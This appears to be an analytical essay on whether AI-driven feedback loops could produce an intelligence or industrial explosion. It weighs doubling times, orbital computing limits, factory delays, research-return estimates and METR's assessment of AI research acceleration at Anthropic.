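Heat is a problem because a satellite, like a planet, can lose it only by radiation. A surface at 60°C radiates at most about 700 watts per square metre. A megawatt of computing would therefore need more than 700 square metres of two-sided radiators, even without the heat they absorb from the Sun and the Earth. Running them at 100°C would reduce the area by more than a third, but the chips would have to be even hotter. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) counts radiator area among the limits that better maintenance can't remove.

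Parrack and Moorhouse nevertheless find cooling "surprisingly manageable" and possibly cheaper than on Earth. The disagreement is mainly about how much the radiators and everything attached to them will weigh. In *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, Tomaswick (2026) reports that Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found the physical constraints prohibitive in several ways and the necessary technology a long way off.

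SpaceX acknowledges that nobody has tested this kind of hardware in space and that technicians couldn't easily repair it. When a chip fails, its share of the solar panels and radiators becomes useless. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that operators may need about 38 per cent more of this supporting hardware over five years to compensate. They also expect slow links between satellites to limit the system to inference at first, so for some time it would be many separate computers.

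### Steady output and doubling

If satellites were added at a steady terawatt a year, it would take 170,000 years to match the power of all the sunlight that falls on the Earth, even if the satellites lasted forever. If each one lasts five years, the total stops growing at five terawatts, about 1/34,000 of that sunlight, because every new satellite then replaces an old one.

Getting there takes only about 21 doublings from 100 gigawatts. It takes 22.4 from the current draw of the world's AI data centres, if that is about 30 gigawatts, and 27 from SpaceX's single gigawatt on the ground. The total time depends much more on how long each doubling takes than on the starting point.

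| Doubling time | Time from 30 gigawatts to all of the Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 336 years |
| 3 years | 67 years |
| 1 year | 22 years |
| 1 month | 22 months |
| 1 week | 5 months |

AI companies could achieve the first few doublings by taking resources from the rest of the economy. The world generates about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, so after seven doublings AI would use all of it. The other fifteen would require the energy industry to keep doubling. US electricity generation grew by less than 3 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025, according to SpaceX's prospectus, and at 3 per cent a year generation takes 23 years to double.

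### How fast an industry could copy itself

The world economy now doubles roughly every fifteen years. In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson compares this with doubling times of about a thousand years in the farming era and a quarter of a million years among foragers. Growth has therefore sped up enormously twice, but two transitions are very little evidence about when a third might come.

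Growth depends on workers as well as machines, and at present factories can't make workers. If robots could do all the physical work and AI all the thinking, an industry could produce its own workforce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) concludes from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought reached a similar figure in 2025. They described an "industrial explosion" in three stages:

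- AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robots replace the workers. With existing physical technology, robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year.
- Microscopic machines assemble products with atomic precision and could eventually copy themselves within days or weeks.

The yearly figure assumes full automation but otherwise relies on existing machinery. The estimate for the third stage is much more speculative because it rests on how costs fall as production grows and on comparisons with living things. Bacteria can copy themselves in under an hour from simple ingredients, but they don't make computer chips. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doublings and the limits that natural resources would impose.

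Robot production is far from either pace, doubling about every three years on average across all types, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Most parts are easy enough to get, but the supply of high-precision reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints, limits humanoid robot production to about 500,000 a year. That is 30 times the present output, or about five doublings, and Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. Once existing capacity is used up, though, manufacturers have to wait for new factories.

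### Waiting for chips and factories

Making advanced chips takes about three months, and building a factory to make them takes years. TSMC, the largest maker of such chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024.

A simple model shows how much such delays matter. Suppose that an industry starts building new capacity at a yearly rate of *g* times its current size, and that each new factory opens *D* years later. The industry's growth rate *x* then satisfies

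*x* = *g* *e*^(−*xD*).

The factories that open today were begun *D* years ago, when the industry was smaller by a factor of *e*^(*xD*). The industry's doubling time is about 0.69/*x*.

| Delay before a factory opens | Doubling time, *g* = 1 | Doubling time, *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 25 days |
| 3 months | 10 months | 2 months |
| 2 years | 20 months | 7.5 months |

Builders who are ten times as productive make the industry double ten times as fast if there is no construction delay, but only 2.6 times as fast if the delay is two years. Weekly doublings would be nearly impossible even with a three-month delay, because the industry would grow about 8,000-fold in that time, and all of the extra capacity would have to be under construction already when the three months began.

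Energy also sets a minimum doubling time. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate the energy used in making it. A solar industry that ran on its own panels and used all their output to make more would still take about eight months to double, with no power left for computing. Better panels would shorten this minimum but not eliminate it.

### Copying hardware and improving methods

A factory that builds more factories adds hardware without improving methods. In Jones's model of research, this raises compute, *C*, whereas the software loop raises efficiency, *A*. The hardware loop has a big advantage because copying a factory requires no new discovery. Twice as many mines, factories and robots should produce about twice as much until land or ores run short, even if good ideas become harder to find. This supports Davidson and MacAskill's view that the case for recursive self-improvement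 is stronger for physical industry than for software.

But the hardware loop is much slower than the software loop. A better method can spread to every existing data centre in the time it takes to copy a file, and algorithmic efficiency already doubles every six to eight months by the estimates given earlier. Training time also limits the speed of the software loop, but faster chips and better training methods can shorten it, while ships, furnaces and chip factories are harder to speed up.

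The two loops can also strengthen each other. For example, an AI system that designed a simpler chip factory would speed up the hardware loop by shortening *D* in the equation.

### The sceptics and their critics

The programmer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot (2026), argues against the idea of rapid industrial growth in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*. His company sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he has dealt with suppliers who ship the wrong part and chips that warp in the oven. He says such problems are manageable, but human speed usually isn't what limits the work. A boat from China takes three weeks regardless of how intelligent the customer is, and a chip takes three months even though people are "barely in the loop".

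Hotz is right about delays, but a delay doesn't limit how much an industry can make. Twice as many chip factories produce twice as many chips in the same three months. In the model above, a three-month delay barely affects an industry that doubles about once a year. His examples are much stronger evidence against doublings every week or month.

Money is another obstacle. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, and investors will pay for a rapidly doubling industry only if they expect somebody to buy its output. Automated labour would make factories cheaper, because wages make up much of their cost once we include the wages of everyone who made the parts. Permits and grid connections can also take years, and automated labour wouldn't do much about permits. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states would have a structural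 advantage in an industrial explosion, and faster approval of construction might be one such advantage.

Some delays have already become much shorter. SpaceX's prospectus gives about two years as the usual time to build a new 100-megawatt data centre. The first part of Colossus, xAI's site in Memphis, took 122 days in a converted factory, and the first part of Colossus II took 91. Much of the usual two years must therefore come from planning and organisation, which AI could speed up. But xAI was installing chips that other companies had made, whereas a self-copying industry would also have to make the chips and the machines that produce them.

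### How soon a planet could fill up

An explosion in software wouldn't quickly produce a planetary computer. AI systems could improve enormously in a year in which the world's stock of chips only doubled. If full automation then allowed the stock to double every year, the computers would draw about 30 terawatts after ten years, which is one and a half times humanity's present energy use but only 1/5,500 of the sunlight reaching the Earth. A planetary computer would take about 22 years to build at that rate, with seven-eighths of the construction in the last three.

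Materials would probably run short before then. If the planet's servers drew 77 watts per kilogram, as an H100 server does, they would weigh 2.2 trillion tonnes, over a thousand times the world's yearly steel production. Even if only one per cent of that were copper, they would need about four times the copper that geologists estimate is left in usable deposits. Engineers could replace some of the copper with aluminium, or mine the Moon and asteroids, but setting up a supply chain in space would also cause delays.

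Building a planet's worth of computers within months would take manufacturing technology that nobody has built, and people would have to let the machines cover their farmland. Improving the chips would be easier. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips could become about two hundred times as efficient as those of 2023. At that limit, engineers could match a planet of today's hardware after about 15 doublings instead of 22, using half a per cent of the sunlight.

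## How strong the feedback is in practice

AI companies can use AI systems in their own research without waiting for new factories, and they already do so on a large scale. Estimates from 2026 by economists and outside evaluators suggest that this already speeds up progress considerably, but that the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself.

### The 15 and 9 per cent

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues applied their model of feedback loops to the available data. In the model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

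- The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. Research effort combines staff, compute for experiments and AI researchers. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.
- The second quantity is how much capability rises with efficiency. Among past models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 went with a gain of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as extra compute.
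- The third quantity is how much each extra point on the index adds to research effort. Hardly any data exist on this.

With the first two at 1 and 6.5, the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that time. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4.

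Both percentages depend on the size of a point. If Epoch AI put twice as many points between any two models, each percentage would roughly halve. The ratio between them wouldn't change, because the gap that is now 16 points would still correspond to a nearly twelvefold increase in compute. The calculation therefore compares a fourfold rise in research effort with the nearly twelvefold rise needed for the loop to sustain itself. On a logarithmic scale, the loop has about 56 per cent of the necessary strength. But a different set of benchmarks could change this ratio by moving the same models closer together or further apart.

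The 9 per cent is also an average. If all the benefit had come from the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### How much more productive are the researchers?

The fourfold gain is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from a survey of Anthropic's own staff, and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Redwood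 Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that a third party should survey or interview the staff instead.

Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With these figures, the calculation gives 2 to 4 per cent per point instead of 9. Even the fourfold figure applies only to the work people do, and the effect on research is smaller because research also needs compute for experiments.

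Records of output avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must therefore have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. The assumption about conciseness is doubtful because AI systems can easily write long code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

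AI's research judgement has improved too. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of human researchers at points where a project could go in different directions. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. On AI research benchmarks, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to optimise something, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems.

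### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's study inside Anthropic, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, until the end of October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees, studied data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no payment.

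METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

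When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. That claim is broader than METR's finding, because much important work has no clear specification and is hard to score.

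METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

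Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other AI developers. The evaluators add that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, and even METR couldn't freely use the unreleased models or Anthropic's internal systems.

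Anthropic's statements have become less cautious. In a public document in August 2026, it said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup did exceed a factor of 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

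Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, basing this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

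### A weak loop can double the pace

Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress, so a doubling does not prove that the feedback is self-sustaining. Suppose new staff and chips raise algorithmic efficiency by 1 per cent, and the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. The first gain improves AI researchers enough to add another 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and so on. The total approaches 2 per cent, so the feedback doubles the effect of the new staff and chips. In general, a loop of strength *k* below 1 multiplies their effect by 1/(1 − *k*).

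| Loop strength | Long-run pace while staff and chips keep growing | If staff and chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Progress slows |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times | Progress slows |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Progress slows |
| 0.8 | 5 times | Progress slows |
| Above 1 | Keeps accelerating | Still accelerates |

If AI accounts for 80 per cent of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, the pace without AI's extra help would have been about 1.2 times the old one, and AI has multiplied it by about 1.6. A feedback loop with a strength of just under 0.4 would be enough to produce that 1.6-fold increase in the long run. The estimate is rough because the pace may not have settled yet, and because part of AI's contribution comes from companies spending much more to run far more AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

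A single improvement in productivity also speeds up progress only temporarily. With a return to research of 1, a tool that permanently doubles every researcher's output eventually makes efficiency twice as high as it would have been. Growth then returns to its old rate because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects to a similar inference from charts of how much research Anthropic has automated. He argues that many software teams now let AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need people. He expects AI to take over any work that can be specified as a task, while people keep the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to formalise. People would then remain a bottleneck even when AI does every well-defined task. This precedent is less reassuring for AI research, because METR measured faster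 progress in the models themselves, not just more code.

### Why estimates of research returns disagree

The 15 per cent threshold depends heavily on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve and how fast staff and compute have grown, and the threshold changes a lot depending on which estimates are used.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
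|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 0.8 | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15 per cent |
| 3-fold | 2-fold | 1.6 | 10 per cent |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7 per cent |

The 10-fold estimate, published by Epoch AI's Anson Ho in February 2026, covers improvements at every stage of building a model. If it is right, even 9 per cent per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But the fourfold productivity gain is probably exaggerated, so the two errors could cancel out.

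Earlier studies also found returns above and below 1. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed methods for estimating such returns and found a return of about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. A follow-up by Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If AI did all the research and needed no extra compute for experiments, progress would slow down at a return of 0.8 and accelerate without outside help at 1.2.

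The studies disagree partly because they count different inputs. Suppose efficiency triples in a year when a company doubles its staff and quadruples its compute for experiments. Attributing all the progress to staff gives a return of 1.6, and attributing it all to compute gives 0.8. Companies have usually expanded both at once, so it's hard to separate their effects using past data.

The same difficulty affects Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results on whether AI labour can replace compute. Both results use data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which means that when researchers become 1 per cent cheaper relative to compute, companies use about 2.6 per cent more research labour for each unit of compute. In the alternative model, where experiments have to grow with the leading AI models,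 the elasticity was about zero, so extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without extra chips.

Experiments use a lot of compute. In 2024 only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. Some methods also help only in large models. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. In the Forethought podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss how this problem could affect automated researchers with small experiment budgets. A method like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, might look unimpressive in a small trial, and the researchers would discard it.

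Data could be another bottleneck, since part of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Davidson doesn't think this would stop an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could help design the practice tasks that models learn from, though developers are only beginning to learn how to do this well.

### What AI researchers expected

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, nine were in academia, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. Seventeen described a path on which AI first becomes very good at programming and then at AI research. Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

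The interviewees disagreed about what would happen after automation, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the frontier companies. The company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they also chose to work there and may already have been more optimistic about AI. The interviews can't separate these explanations.

The interviews also don't show how common each view is. Only about one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and they recruited many of the participants through personal contacts or because of their publications on self-improvement. The interviews also ended just before the period in which METR found faster progress.

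Seventeen of the 25 thought companies or governments would increasingly reserve AI systems with advanced programming or research skills for internal use. One reason they gave was that compute used to serve customers isn't available for research. If they are right, public models will become a worse guide to how strong the feedback is.

### Naam's case for a weak loop

Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) argues that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam saw no signs of runaway acceleration, though he expects progress to remain extremely fast by the standards of other technologies. He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Applying Cunningham and colleagues' calculation to the self-reported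 gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey gives a similar result, with the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, is the best evidence against Naam, though it isn't a direct reply. A loop with a tenth to a fifth of the necessary strength would raise the long-run pace by only 11 to 25 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.6. But using the 1.4-fold acceleration across all developers and the same 80 per cent share for AI, the implied strength is just over a fifth, close to the top of Naam's range.

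Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that public data can mislead. The scores of unreleased models make it much less plausible that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone looking only at released models could still argue for that explanation. Mowshowitz also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

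Naam's follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), also uses company data. He converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR's time horizon at an 80 per cent success rate. The resulting horizons are 33 times as long as the tasks models manage in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. The size of the gap alone wouldn't show that progress is slow, since both horizons could be growing at the same rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

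Naam and METR could both be right, because METR measured well-specified tasks and Naam's data come from messier ones. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first on narrow tasks with results that a program can check, such as optimising code, than across the whole range of useful work. The feedback could become self-sustaining for those narrow tasks while the wider range of work still depended on people. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that this dispute is the right focus for AI safety. He had already written, in introducing Naam's September essay, that AI will probably become strongly superhuman in most respects even without an explosion.

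### Measurements that could settle it

A company could test the size hypothesis by training models with the same methods but one, ten and a hundred times as much compute, then comparing them on tasks chosen in advance. Ordinary product releases can't provide this comparison, because methods, data and compute all change between them.

To test the explosion hypothesis, a company could give a fixed group of people a fixed number of chips and let them use each new AI system they develop to improve the next. If successive doublings of efficiency took eight, seven and six months, the feedback from AI would be enough to keep progress accelerating. If they took eight, ten and thirteen months, progress would be slowing. The group would need enough chips to try methods that work only at large scale.

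Generation times would help distinguish a singularity from other fast growth. A company can double its pace by making each new model twice as large an improvement or by releasing equally large improvements twice as often. Ord proves that growth can't be singular unless the time for each generation rapidly approaches zero, and only the second method shortens that time.

Companies could also record what share of their technical advances came from AI. They would have to weight each advance by how much compute it saved, since a hundred small code changes may matter less than one new training method. A rising share wouldn't by itself show that AI was speeding up progress, because AI might be replacing researchers while efficiency grew no faster than before.

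The most direct test of the 15 per cent threshold would be to randomly assign research teams with the same staff and compute to older or newer models. A 15 per cent difference in progress would be hard to detect with a few dozen teams. But if the models were five points apart on the index, meeting the threshold would mean that teams with the newer model made about twice as much progress.
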